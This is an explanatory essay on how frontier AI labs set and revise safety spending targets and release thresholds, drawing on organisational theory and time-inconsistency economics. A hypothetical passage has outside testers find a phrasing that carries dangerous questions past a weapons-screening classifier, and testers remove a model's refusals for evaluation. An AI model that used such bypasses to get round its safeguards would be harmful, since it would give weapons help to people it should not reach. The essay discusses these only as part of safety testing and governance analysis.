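# How AI labs set and revise safety investment and release thresholds

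## What safety targets and release thresholds are, and who sets them

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, set their own safety rules. Some of the rules concern safety investment, meaning the money, staff or computing power ("compute") that a company devotes to making its models safe. Others are release thresholds, which are conditions a model must meet, or levels of danger it must stay below, before the company releases it or continues training it. Companies publish their thresholds in documents generally called safety frameworks, which they often revise. The changelog at the end of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers nine versions in under three years.

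### Input targets and output thresholds

An input target fixes how much a company puts into safety, such as a tenth of its research budget or a minimum number of staff. The first version of Anthropic's policy included a small one. When the company tested a model for dangerous abilities, it would use 1% of compute for elicitation, which means drawing out everything the model can do. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the figure with a general requirement to match the effort it would expect from real attackers.

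An output threshold sets a result that a lab must achieve, regardless of how much it spends. In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) graded models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomous action, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would develop it further only if it scored high or lower. Safeguards are measures that reduce a model's risk, such as filtering its answers, monitoring its use and protecting its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) from theft.

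Meeting a safety investment target doesn't guarantee meeting a release threshold, because nobody knows how much a given amount of spending reduces danger. If a company keeps its safety share at 10% while its total compute triples, its safety compute also triples and it has kept its promise. But if its newest model is now worth stealing for a foreign intelligence service, that increase may be far too small. In the hardest cases, one company may be unable to provide enough protection however much it spends. Anthropic (2026), explaining the third version of its policy, cited a report in which the research institute RAND judged protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Conversely, a small developer may spend nothing on safety and still stay under every threshold, because a model too weak to help anyone build a weapon needs no filter to prevent it from doing so.

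A company under pressure can also game either kind of target. Safety spending has no agreed definition, so a company short of its target share can relabel ordinary product work as safety. A company facing a threshold may be tempted to test less rigorously or interpret unclear results in its own favour. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, report that Anthropic gave a version of this problem as a reason for rewriting its policy. Reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, which would reintroduce an input target.

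Some published goals fit neither description. Since February 2026, Anthropic has kept a public roadmap of safety projects it plans to complete, such as central records of all its critical development work. These goals measure completed work, but not what it cost or how dangerous the models remain.

### The parts of a safety framework

METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared the twelve safety frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Its report, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), lists nine recurring elements, none of them about how much a company spends. For most purposes, they reduce to five parts: a capability threshold, an evaluation, required safeguards, a decision maker and a procedure for amendment. A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which a company says it needs stronger safeguards.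 Nine of the twelve frameworks had such thresholds, eight had conditions for halting development, and all twelve had some provision for updating the document.

Suppose that before training a model called Plover, a lab sets a capability threshold for biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it gives significant help to someone with no more than an undergraduate science degree. Whether the help is significant depends on the baseline used for comparison. In the excerpts that METR collected, OpenAI measures help against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind against a baseline without generative AI. Plover's maker also picks a fixed baseline. If it used rivals' current models instead, Plover's added help would look smaller with every rival release, however dangerous the whole field became.

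Partway through training, the company's testers take a copy of Plover, remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests and tune it for biology, because someone who stole the model might do the same. In 2023 OpenAI promised to run tests of this kind and to repeat them whenever effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, had more than doubled. The testers then recruit 40 science graduates for a harmless laboratory task that resembles the dangerous one. Twenty use Plover and 20 use a search engine. Everyone has agreed beforehand that doubling the success rate will count as significant help. Six people succeed with the search engine and 11 with Plover, one short of the threshold.

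Anthropic has described a similar problem with real results. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but those tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic wrote that it put the safeguards in place anyway in cases like these. Plover's maker does the same and treats the threshold as crossed.

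When a model crosses a capability threshold, the company must have the matching safeguards ready, and the release stops only if they are missing or too weak. Plover's safeguards are a classifier, which is a second model that screens questions and answers for weapons content, and stronger protection of the weights. Two weeks before launch, outside testers find a phrasing that gets nearly any dangerous question past the classifier. By then the company has exceeded its input target, spending 12% of its compute on safety against a pledge of 10%, but it still cannot release Plover because the classifier is too weak.

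The safety committee recommends a delay. The chief executive could accept that or release Plover only to vetted customers, which OpenAI described in 2023 as a potentially effective way to reduce risk. The chief executive chooses to wait. Engineers retrain the classifier, and the outside testers try for another month to break it without success. The chief executive then signs the release and sends the papers to the board. Afterwards, the testers propose an amendment. They learned very little from a result of 11 against 6, so next time they want a larger trial, with the threshold set at a tripled success rate. The larger trial is clearly an improvement, but whether the new threshold is also an improvement depends on why the testers want it.

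In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI judged that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for a model at the High level, and during development as well for a model at the Critical level.

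### Who decides, and who can change the document

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. In the 2023 version of this process, "leadership" meant the chief executive or someone the chief executive had designated. Leadership also appointed the group's members, in consultation with the board, and could act without the group, so the group could not block a release by withholding its advice. The board could reverse leadership's decisions. OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) describes the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee announced in May 2024 that oversees major model releases.

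Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, jointly approve each risk report, the company's published assessment of the overall risk from its models and of the safeguards in place. They also decide on any training or release plans that depend on the report. The board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, normally receive the report after it is approved. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models impose much of the risk anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the report first.

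The Trust began with five trustees, under arrangements meant to keep them free of any financial interest in Anthropic. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes a plan for the Trust to elect a majority of the board within four years. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's share-offering document that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

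Amendments go through nearly the same process as releases. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, which does not have to agree. Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, any team could propose a change, the advisory group reviewed it, and the chief executive decided, though the board could again reverse the decision. So the people bound by a threshold at release also propose or adopt its replacement. A fair defence is that they know the models best and that the early thresholds were guesses, as OpenAI acknowledged when it published its own levels and called them "speculative". But this process lets a company change a threshold without the agreement of anyone outside it.

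### The main frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first safety framework on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed with a trial version on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. Most of the others stem from a summit in Seoul that month, where the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to a common set of promises.

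Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would state the thresholds at which severe risks from a model would become "intolerable" and explain how the company had chosen them. If no safeguard could keep a risk below its threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model, which is a general form of what people call a pause commitment. Each company set its own thresholds, taking advice from its home government "as appropriate". The signatories promised only "sufficient resources", without giving a figure. They could change their approach if they told the public and gave reasons.

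Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR counted nine companies that had added frameworks to the original three: Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Six of the sixteen Seoul signatories were still not on METR's list about ten months after the deadline: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Legislators have since added legal duties. California requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. OpenAI addresses that requirement in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which partly overlaps with its voluntary framework.

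### When results and targets diverge

A company that misses a target can change what it does, by spending more, delaying a launch or building better safeguards, or it can change the target. In a minor case from its first year under its policy, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, disclosed the lapse, and in the next version of the policy allowed six months between rounds. Anthropic (2026) said the longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. That may well be right, but an outsider would see the same thing if a company had loosened a rule because it was inconvenient. Anthropic has since acknowledged this hazard, and now writes that it will strive not to make its roadmap goals less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them.

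Several sources can help explain whether a company changes its results or its targets when the two diverge, and why. Organisational theorists have worked out when failure should lead decision makers to seek a remedy and when it should lead them to lower their targets, and economists have modelled how a close rival affects that choice. These predictions need testing, and AI offers only a few companies and three years of history. Older industries offer many more firms and missed targets, but the analogy with AI may not hold. The AI companies' own documents provide dates and exact wording, so anyone can compare a threshold before and after an awkward launch, though the reasons in them are the ones the company chose to publish. Spending figures can show whether a company delivered a pledged share of compute, but they are a poor guide to what the spending achieved. Outside assessors can check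 whether a company did what it had written down, as far as the company lets them look.

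## Theory: how organisations choose a target and change it after success or failure

Economists traditionally assumed that a firm picks whichever option has the highest pay-off. To do that, managers would have to know every option, foresee the results of each and rank them all on a single scale. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), objected that there was no evidence that people make, or could make, such calculations in choices of any complexity. An AI company choosing a release threshold would find them especially hard, because it would need the probabilities of disasters that have never happened.

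### Simon and the good-enough option

Simon's decision maker divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones and takes the first satisfactory option. Psychologists call the dividing line the aspiration level, and Simon later called the procedure satisficing. His example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next. The seller accepts an offer of $16,000. An offer of $25,000 would be better, but the seller never gets to choose between the two.

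Settling for a good enough option can save a lot of effort. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about a septillion (10^24) variations. He cut the number worth examining to fewer than 100 by looking for a clearly winning position instead of the best possible move.

A seller who doesn't know the market arrives at the $15,000 figure through experience, by starting high and adjusting as offers come in. Simon proposed a principle, which he admitted was vague, that the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Lowering it brings the search to an end, because a seller who held out for $40,000 in a $15,000 market would never sell.

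The seller can also keep the price and widen the search, say by advertising in another town. Simon thought that decision makers mix the two responses in different proportions, with the more persistent ones relying more on wider search. Plover's maker was persistent in this way when it repaired its classifier, since it could have accepted one known hole. Simon also thought that aspiration levels probably rise and fall in different ways.

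A house seller risks little by lowering the asking price after low offers, because the offers are good evidence of what the house is worth. An AI company that struggles to build a safeguard learns something about what it takes to build, but nothing about how dangerous the model is.

### Cyert and March: search, slack and one goal at a time

Richard Cyert and James March, who worked with Simon, built these ideas into a theory of companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They argued that a result below the aspiration level starts a "problemistic search" for a remedy, which stops once an acceptable one turns up. According to Sinha, Bromiley and Joseph in *Aspiration Adaptation*, managers above the level tend to leave things as they are, while managers below it look for a remedy in the area where the failure occurred. *An experimental study of micro level heterogeneity in problemistic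 search* adds that the mix of nearby and distant solutions shifts towards distant ones after poor results. So when outsiders break an AI company's classifier, its engineers would probably retrain it before anyone suggests redesigning the product or postponing it for a year.

Search only starts if people agree that something has gone wrong, and often they don't. *Content and process* (Gaba and Joseph, 2023) reviews studies in which some managers reacted to a poor result by looking for a solution and others by reading the result more favourably. A favourable reading is easier when feedback comes from several measures, such as when a model fails one biology test and passes four.

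Cyert and March also gave a large role to slack, the spare resources that build up in good times. They thought it accumulates without managers intending it. Slack reduces conflict, because projects with different aims can all get money and nobody has to decide which aim matters most. It also serves as a reserve when results worsen. Slack can fund a research group for years even if its work brings in no revenue. This suggests that safety teams grow in good times, but the theory explains less about what happens to them afterwards. Gaba and Joseph note that the theory doesn't specify when a company will use its slack to reduce conflict and when it will put the money into innovation.

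Slack postpones conflicts between goals, but Cyert and March thought companies never fully settle them. Sales staff and engineers want different things, and the company copes partly by attending to its goals in turn. When one goal is above its aspiration level, managers move on to the next. Later researchers, cited by Gaba and Joseph, found that companies reacted to a shortfall on a less important goal only when they were doing well on the more important one.

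An AI company that puts keeping up with rivals first will give a safety shortfall proper attention only when it is comfortably ahead, whereas one that puts safety first will deal with the shortfall even while it is losing customers. A safety framework is in effect a public statement that safety comes first, at least above a certain level of danger. Researchers can check that statement by looking at what the company did when it was behind on safety and also behind its rivals.

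### The update rule and a worked example

Cyert and March also wrote down how the aspiration level moves from one period to the next:

A(t) = a1·A(t-1) + a2·P(t-1) + a3·C(t-1)

A is the aspiration level, P is the company's own performance and C is the performance of comparable companies. The weights a1, a2 and a3 add up to one, so the new target is a weighted average of the old target, the company's last result and the last result of comparable companies.

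Suppose a company aims to spend 10% of its computing power on safety but spends 6%, while its rivals spend 4%. If the next target gives a weight of 0.5 to the old target, 0.3 to the company's own spending and 0.2 to rivals' spending, it will be 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.6%. All these numbers are invented.

The result depends on whether the company responds to the shortfall. In one version of the example, its spending stays at 6%. In the other, the company moves its spending halfway towards the previous period's target each period, so spending rises from 6% to 8% in the first period. Rivals' spending stays at 4% in both versions.

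| Period | Target if spending stays at 6% | Target if spending responds | Spending if it responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 8 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| In the long run | 5.2 | 4 | 4 |

The company that does nothing is above its target by period 3 without spending any more on safety, because the target has fallen. The final target of 5.2% is an average of the company's own 6% and its rivals' 4%, weighted three to two. The original 10% has no effect on it.

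The company that responds looks much better at first. But by the time its spending reaches 8%, its target has dropped to 7.6%. From then on its spending is always above target, so it keeps cutting, and by period 8 it spends less than it did at the start. Matching the target doesn't stop the decline. If spending and target were both 6%, the company would have no reason to change its spending, but the rivals' 4% would still pull the next target down, and spending would follow. Both keep falling towards 4%, because the rivals' spending doesn't change. Giving rivals less weight slows the decline but doesn't change where it ends. The company that adjusts its spending to its target therefore ends up with lower spending and a lower target than the company that ignores its target, because the second company's constant 6% spending keeps its target from falling as far.

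Rivals can raise a company's spending in the same way. If they spent 12%, the responsive company would eventually spend 12% too. The example leaves out rivals who react to the company. Models of competition deal with that case.

The outcome changes a good deal if rivals carry no weight and their 0.2 goes to the old target, making the weights 0.7 on the old target and 0.3 on the company's own spending. The passive company's target now falls to 6%, which is what it was already spending. The responsive company's spending and target meet at 8.5%. With no influence from rivals, the original 10% target permanently raises the responsive company's spending. An ambitious first target is therefore worth having for such a company, even if it never meets it.

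The long decline to 4% also requires the company to cut spending whenever it exceeds the target. Sinha and colleagues note that managers who have beaten a target tend not to change what they are doing. If so, spending would stay at 8% and the target would settle at 6.4%. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what companies do with safety money beyond what they need to keep their promises.

Researchers have proposed other formulas, some of which lead to the opposite prediction. Sinha and colleagues compare the original with three of them. In the "switching" model, a firm below the industry average aims for the average, but a firm at or above it aims slightly higher than its own last result, typically 5% higher. A company that spends 6% when rivals spend 4% would then aim for 6.3% and keep raising its target. Another formula gives the firm separate aspiration levels based on its own past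 and its peers, so the same result can be a success against one and a failure against the other. The third combines past and peers into a single weighted average, and in one study the best-fitting weight on the industry was 0.8. When Sinha and colleagues tested all four on MBA students running simulated battery firms, the formula with two separate levels fitted best.

Any formula of this kind may also be too simple. Schwartz (2008), in *The role of aspirations and aspirations adaptation in explaining satisficing*, drew on long interviews about how people set profit goals. The interviews suggested that success tends to raise aspirations, but that the relationship is more complicated than the theory implies.

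### When survival matters more than the target

The update rule has a single dividing line between success and failure. March and Zur Shapira, in *Variable Risk Preferences and the Focus of Attention* (1992), added a second, the survival point, below which the organisation ceases to exist. How much risk managers take depends on which of the two they are focusing on and how far they are from it. Managers focusing on a target they have missed take risks to reach it, while those focusing on survival and just above the survival point avoid them. Managers with plenty of resources can also take risks, because a loss won't take them below either line. Ross (2021), in *Aspirations or survival*, tested the idea in four randomised studies. In the first, people focusing on the aspiration level chose the risky option more often when they were below it than when above it.

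A shortage of cash could make an AI company either less or more cautious about releasing a product. If its managers expect to run out of money, they may see delay as the greater danger and shorten the testing. If they think an accident would finish the company, they may see releasing too early as the greater danger. Airlines seem to fall into the second group. Gaba and Joseph describe a study in which airlines responded more strongly to poor safety when their profits were low, because a crash on top of losses could end the business. I would be wary of assuming that AI companies would respond the same way, because people know immediately which airline has had a crash, while it may take months to establish which AI model helped an attacker, if anyone ever does.

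A company far ahead of its rivals has slack and no immediate worry about survival. It could delay a release for a long time or spend more on safety, but it could equally make a bold release, and the theory doesn't predict which it will choose. The theory predicts more clearly that a company will take risks when it is slightly behind its target and has enough money to keep going. Its managers are focused on the target they are missing, and fear for the company's survival doesn't deter them.

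### Selten: several goals and no common scale

The economist Reinhard Selten's theory of aspiration adaptation deals with companies that pursue several goals and cannot combine them into one score. Each goal has its own scale with a few steps, and the decision maker changes one goal by one step at a time. *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements* (Selten, 2011) also describes an urgency order, which determines which goal the decision maker tries to improve first, and a retreat variable, which is the goal the decision maker lowers when the current combination turns out to be impossible.

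Suppose a company wants to launch a model in March and spend 10% of its computing power on safety, but finds that it can't do both. If the safety share is the retreat variable, meaning the goal that gives way, the company tries March with 8%, finds that this is also impossible, and settles on March with 6%. If the launch date is the retreat variable, it tries June with 10%, which works. In both cases the company stops searching because it can't tighten either goal by a single step. It never asks whether June with 10% is better than March with 6%, because it has no common scale on which to compare them. Its staff, chips and knowledge are the same in both cases, so the outcomes differ only because a different goal gives way.

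Selten and his colleagues tested the theory on people running simulated businesses. Participants used several goals in over 90% of periods. They mostly changed these goals as the theory predicts, raising exactly one when an improvement was possible and lowering exactly one when they could not meet all of them together.

One of the simulated businesses was a financial firm facing rare but severe crises. Participants knew that a crisis would almost certainly come, but not how bad it would be. Some had to state goals, which could include how severe a wave of defaults the firm should survive. Others only chose the investments, and took on more and more risk as long as nothing went wrong. Selten's explanation was that they had learned nothing about crises from quiet periods, and that having to state a goal made people notice this. An AI company with a long run of uneventful releases is in much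 the same position regarding rare disasters.

Selten called the theory a "point of departure" that would probably need extensive experiments before it fitted real behaviour (quoted in Rosenfeld and Kraus, *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories*). As described so far, the theory also sets no limit on how far goals can be lowered. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) adapts it for software that approves or blocks AI agents' actions, and adds minimum levels that the system may never go below. If every option falls below at least one minimum, the system rejects them all. A pause commitment is a minimum of this kind, provided that the company can't lower it the way it can lower its other goals.

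### The rival explanation: a rational firm that learns

Many economists never accepted this way of thinking about firms. In his Nobel lecture, Simon complained that Edward Mason, Fritz Machlup and Milton Friedman did not object to it as long as nobody called it economics. A simpler explanation for a falling target is that the company set it when it knew little, and has since learned that the danger is smaller or the safeguard more expensive than it thought.

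Satisficing is hard to distinguish from maximising. *Rationalizing Organizational Change* reports a simulation of agents who always chose the strategy with the best expected result, but the usual statistical methods were very likely to identify them as satisficers. Several of the field's founding studies may contain the same error.

A shopping problem that Rosenfeld and Kraus gave to computer science students helps to explain why. The students had to write a program that buys a television. Prices average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 200, and each extra shop adds 15 to the cost. The best rule is to buy at any price below about 789, however many shops one has already visited. A buyer who knows these figures has no reason to raise that limit after ten expensive shops, though a satisficer probably will. Raising it is rational for a buyer who doesn't know the figures, because the ten shops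 suggest that televisions cost more than expected. AI companies are nearly always in the position of the buyer who doesn't know the figures.

The reason for a shortfall can help distinguish a rational company from one that follows the Cyert and March rule. Suppose that a supplier delivers chips late and a company's safety spending drops from 8% to 6% for half a year. The delay gives no information about how dangerous the models are. A rational company might spend less during the shortage but would keep its target for the following year, whereas a company following the Cyert and March rule would lower it.

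A company that learns about danger should change its thresholds whenever important evidence comes in, even if it is meeting them easily, and bad news should make them stricter. If it uses all it knows when it sets a target, outsiders shouldn't be able to predict the next change from a shortfall the company could already foresee. Repeated changes that all loosen the rule, each just before it would have constrained the company, are difficult to explain as learning.

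A company's response to its rivals is weaker evidence of satisficing. A satisficing company copies its peers because they define what counts as normal, but a rational company may also respond to them, either because their conduct contains information or because it changes what the company could lose by waiting.

### Predictions for AI companies

The theories make a number of predictions that documents, spending figures and outside assessments can test.

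1. After a failed test or a missed target, a company tries a remedy close to the failure, such as retraining a filter or extending a deadline. It changes the threshold itself only when such remedies fail or become too expensive. A company that loosens a threshold without trying anything else first would count against problemistic search.

2. Targets move towards what the company already does. They should fall after shortfalls, but they should also rise when the company meets them easily. If they only ever fall, the simple update rule is wrong, and Simon's suspicion that upward and downward changes work differently looks better.

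3. Companies become more alike. The strictest loosen their rules and the laxest tighten theirs. Under the switching model, by contrast, companies that are above average keep raising their own standards.

4. Safety investment grows after good financial results. If commercial goals come first, companies also deal with safety shortfalls faster when business is going well.

5. Companies that are solvent but slightly behind take the greatest risks with releases. For a company close to running out of money, the direction depends on whether its managers fear bankruptcy or an accident more.

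6. When goals conflict, the same one gives way again and again, in small steps. A company that repeatedly shortens its testing to keep its launch dates has shown which goal is its retreat variable, whatever order its framework gives. A large rewrite that changes many goals at once would fit Selten's theory badly.

7. If companies are learning rationally, their revisions follow new evidence about danger or about the cost of safeguards, and they tighten rules about as readily as they loosen them when the evidence calls for it. The stated reasons should also be ones that would have justified the change if the company had been in no difficulty at the time.

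## Theory: which assumptions fail when the goal itself moves

Under the Cyert and March rule, a company's own results help to set its next target. Judging the company against that target therefore partly compares it with its own past results. Cost-benefit analysis, progress reports and public promises all assume a fixed goal, and each fails in a different way when the goal moves.

### Preferences that depend on past results

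Managers who use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to release a model need to know how bad they consider a disaster compared with a delay. March (1978), in *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice*, described rational choice as two guesses, one about the consequences of an action and one about what the decision maker will want when those consequences arrive. Satisficing and related ideas mostly deal with the first guess. The standard theory assumes that wants stay the same whatever happens in the meantime.

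Suppose a three-month delay would cost a company $300 million and lower the chance of a disaster by half a percentage point. Its managers count a disaster as a loss of $100 billion, so the delay is worth $500 million to them and they wait. A year later, after several launches without incident, they face the same choice with the same costs and probabilities. But they have grown used to the risk and now count a disaster as a loss of $50 billion. The delay is worth only $250 million to them, so they launch. Each decision is correct by the managers' preferences at the time and wrong by their preferences in the other year, and the theory gives no basis for choosing between the two sets of preferences.

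Some economists would deny that the preferences changed. They can attribute any change in behaviour to a change in circumstances, even an unobserved one. This preserves the theory but makes it compatible with any history a threshold could have, and an outsider still has to find out what changed.

In *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, Bell, Raiffa and Tversky doubt that people have orderly preferences in the first place. They describe an experiment by McNeil and colleagues, who asked patients, graduate students and doctors to choose between two treatments for lung cancer. The first killed 10 patients in 100 straight away but left more alive after five years. The second killed nobody during treatment. When the outcomes were stated as deaths, 61% chose the second treatment, but only 37% did when the same outcomes were stated as survivors. Most people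 who saw that they had been inconsistent wanted to change an answer but weren't sure which one.

Like the people in the experiment on wording, a safety committee might judge a filter differently if told that it "stops 99% of dangerous requests" rather than that it "lets through one in a hundred". Because the experiment tested wording, it is only indirect evidence that a run of successes changes what people want. But it does make it less likely that a threshold reflects a settled preference the company had all along.

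### The moving yardstick

As Levitt and March (1988) explain in *Organizational Learning*, a company that meets its safety target five years in a row may not be doing well, because managers can redefine what the target measures or change the level that counts as success.

How quickly the target adapts also matters. A target that adapts very quickly stays close to current performance, so whether the organisation meets it is almost a matter of chance. If the target adapts very slowly, the organisation may succeed or fail for years. If every firm aims for the industry average, some will stay above it and others below. In all these cases success depends very little on what the organisation did, but its managers draw lessons from it anyway. Levitt and March call this superstitious learning. An AI company with a very easy threshold would pass with almost any testing method, and would come to trust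 whichever one it used.

Google DeepMind has reworded its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research in a way that could hide a real acceleration. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores twelve companies' frameworks, an earlier version referred to "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", and a later one to acceleration from "historical rates". Suppose research speeds up by 30% a year. Against the fixed baseline, the pace more than doubles within three years. But if testers took "historical" to mean the average of the previous three years, the pace would always be about 1.65 times the baseline and would never reach double, however fast research became. The new wording allows that reading but doesn't require it. Zhu (2026) notes in *Silent Revision* that the company described its capability levels as "sharpened" in its announcement.

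Individuals are often good at reinterpreting their aims so that they seem to have succeeded. Organisations have some protection against this, because people who opposed a policy have no reason to go along with the reinterpretation, and new leaders tend to judge their predecessors' results unfavourably. Levitt and March think reinterpretation is easiest where the leadership is stable and the organisation is tightly integrated, as it may be in a company that its founders still run.

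### A limit that rises by a tenth each time

A moving limit can do a lot of damage without any single change looking serious. Suppose a company makes ten releases, each with a 1% risk of disaster, and that the risks are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2) … (1 − p10),

where p1 is the risk from the first release, and so on. With every p at 1%, the total is about 9.6%. Now suppose the company allows each release to carry 10% more risk than the last one, so that the limit goes from 1% to 1.1%, then to 1.21%. The tenth release carries about 2.4%, and the total is about 14.85%, more than half as much again.

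| Release | Risk with a fixed limit (%) | Risk with a moving limit (%) | Total so far, fixed (%) | Total so far, moving (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.46 | 4.90 | 5.96 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.36 | 9.56 | 14.85 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 6.12 | 18.21 | 44.21 |

Over the first ten releases, the risk of a disaster rises by no more than about 0.2 percentage points from one model to the next. Nobody can measure the risk that finely, so a tester who compared each model with the one before could honestly report nine times in a row that the risk was about the same. Comparing the tenth model with the first would show that the risk had more than doubled.

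A fixed limit on the risk of each release can also let total risk grow. A company that releases models twice as often under a 1% limit takes nearly twice the total risk in a year. To keep the yearly total constant, it would have to tighten the limit for each release.

### A promise that its author can rewrite

Companies publish thresholds partly so others will act on them. A rival may slow down if it believes the leading company will stop at a certain point, an engineer may take a job because of that promise, and a government may hold off legislating. All of them have to decide before they know whether the company will keep its word.

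Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed why such a promise can fail even if the person making it is sincere. Their main example from everyday policy is a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build there, so it announces that it won't pay for dams. But people know that once the houses are up, the government's best choice will be to protect them. So they build the houses, and the government builds the dams. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the plan that was best when the government made it is no longer the best choice later.

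In the two-period version of the mathematics, a policymaker chooses policies π1 and π2, other people make decisions x1 and x2, and S measures how well things turn out for society. The early decision x1 depends on what people expect π2 to be. A policymaker who waits until the second period and then does what is best, taking x1 as given, chooses π2 so that

(∂S/∂x2)(∂x2/∂π2) + ∂S/∂π2 = 0.

A policymaker who could commit in advance would choose π2 so that

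(∂S/∂x2)(∂x2/∂π2) + ∂S/∂π2 + (∂x1/∂π2)[∂S/∂x1 + (∂S/∂x2)(∂x2/∂x1)] = 0.

The extra term is the effect that expecting the later policy had on people's earlier decisions. By the second period people have already made those decisions, so the policymaker leaves the term out. The two conditions agree only if people's earlier decisions don't depend on the later policy, or if those decisions make no difference to the outcome.

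The same thing can happen to a pause commitment. Suppose that by pausing, a company would lose 5, in arbitrary units, and gain 3 in avoided danger. If rivals believe its promise to pause, they will hurry less, which is worth another 4 to the company. A company that makes the promise and keeps it gains 3 + 4 − 5 = 2. But by the time it has to pause, the rivals have already slowed down, so it has the 4 whatever it does. Pausing would now lose it 5 and gain it only 3, so it rewrites the rule. Rivals who foresee this won't slow down in the first place, and the company ends up with 0 instead of the 2 it would have gained if it had been unable to change the rule.

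Kydland and Prescott say that policymakers who act this way aren't "stupid or evil", or even short-sighted. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, finds it surprising that the problem arises even in a society where everyone has identical tastes. Different leaders could still change what an AI company does, since leaders who valued the avoided danger at 6 would pause without having promised to. Reputation may also help, because a company that expects to face this choice many times loses credibility for all the later ones if it doesn't pause at the first. But reputation helps less if the company thinks this one model will decide who leads the industry.

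As a remedy, Kydland and Prescott suggested rules simple enough that anyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and a slow procedure for changing them except in emergencies. For example, Congress could set monetary and fiscal rules that took effect only after two years. An AI company could announce that any loosening of a threshold takes effect after six months, while any tightening applies at once. The hard part would be writing the emergency exception, because a company under pressure would call a rival's release an emergency.

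AI companies face few obstacles of this sort. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, which some observers considered a weakening, no outside body could object or demand reasons. California's law requires companies to comply with their frameworks, but Zhu explains that a company making a material change only has to publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. A company about to break its own rule can therefore stay within the law by rewriting the rule first.

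### March's case for changing goals

March thought that a moving goal, which has so far looked like a defect, was often a sign of intelligence. NYU Stern's *The Technology of Foolishness* summarises another of his essays, in which he said modern society takes it on faith that people begin with goals and then choose actions to serve them. He argued that people often discover their goals by trying something and finding out what they value in the result. If he is right, an organisation that fixes its goals before it acts commits itself to the preferences it held when it knew least.

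In the 1988 reprint of *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice*, March recalls a student asking whether formal decision procedures might make people's real decisions worse. He answered that the case for the procedures rested on theorems, which hold if someone has specified the situation correctly, and on clients' willingness to pay for the advice. He admitted the question was more reasonable than his answer. *March and the pursuit of organizational intelligence* (2020) concludes from his career that organisations need both rational procedure and "sensible foolishness", because their goals are unstable and inconsistent.

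This argument is strong for AI thresholds because the early ones were guesses, which could be too strict or too lenient. A company might promise never to release a model that scores above 80% on a hacking exam. A year later, one of its models scores above 80% by reciting textbook exercises but can't break into a real network. Another scores below 80% but is very good at persuading employees to reveal their passwords. The threshold would block the harmless model and allow the release of the dangerous one. The company could learn this only by building and testing both models, and keeping the threshold would mean ignoring the best evidence it has.

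Staff who think a rule is wrong are also more tempted to interpret unclear results in the company's favour. Binding promises are only worth making if the rule is roughly right. If the danger in the pause example turned out to be imaginary, a company that kept its word would get 4 − 5 = −1, which is worse than never having promised.

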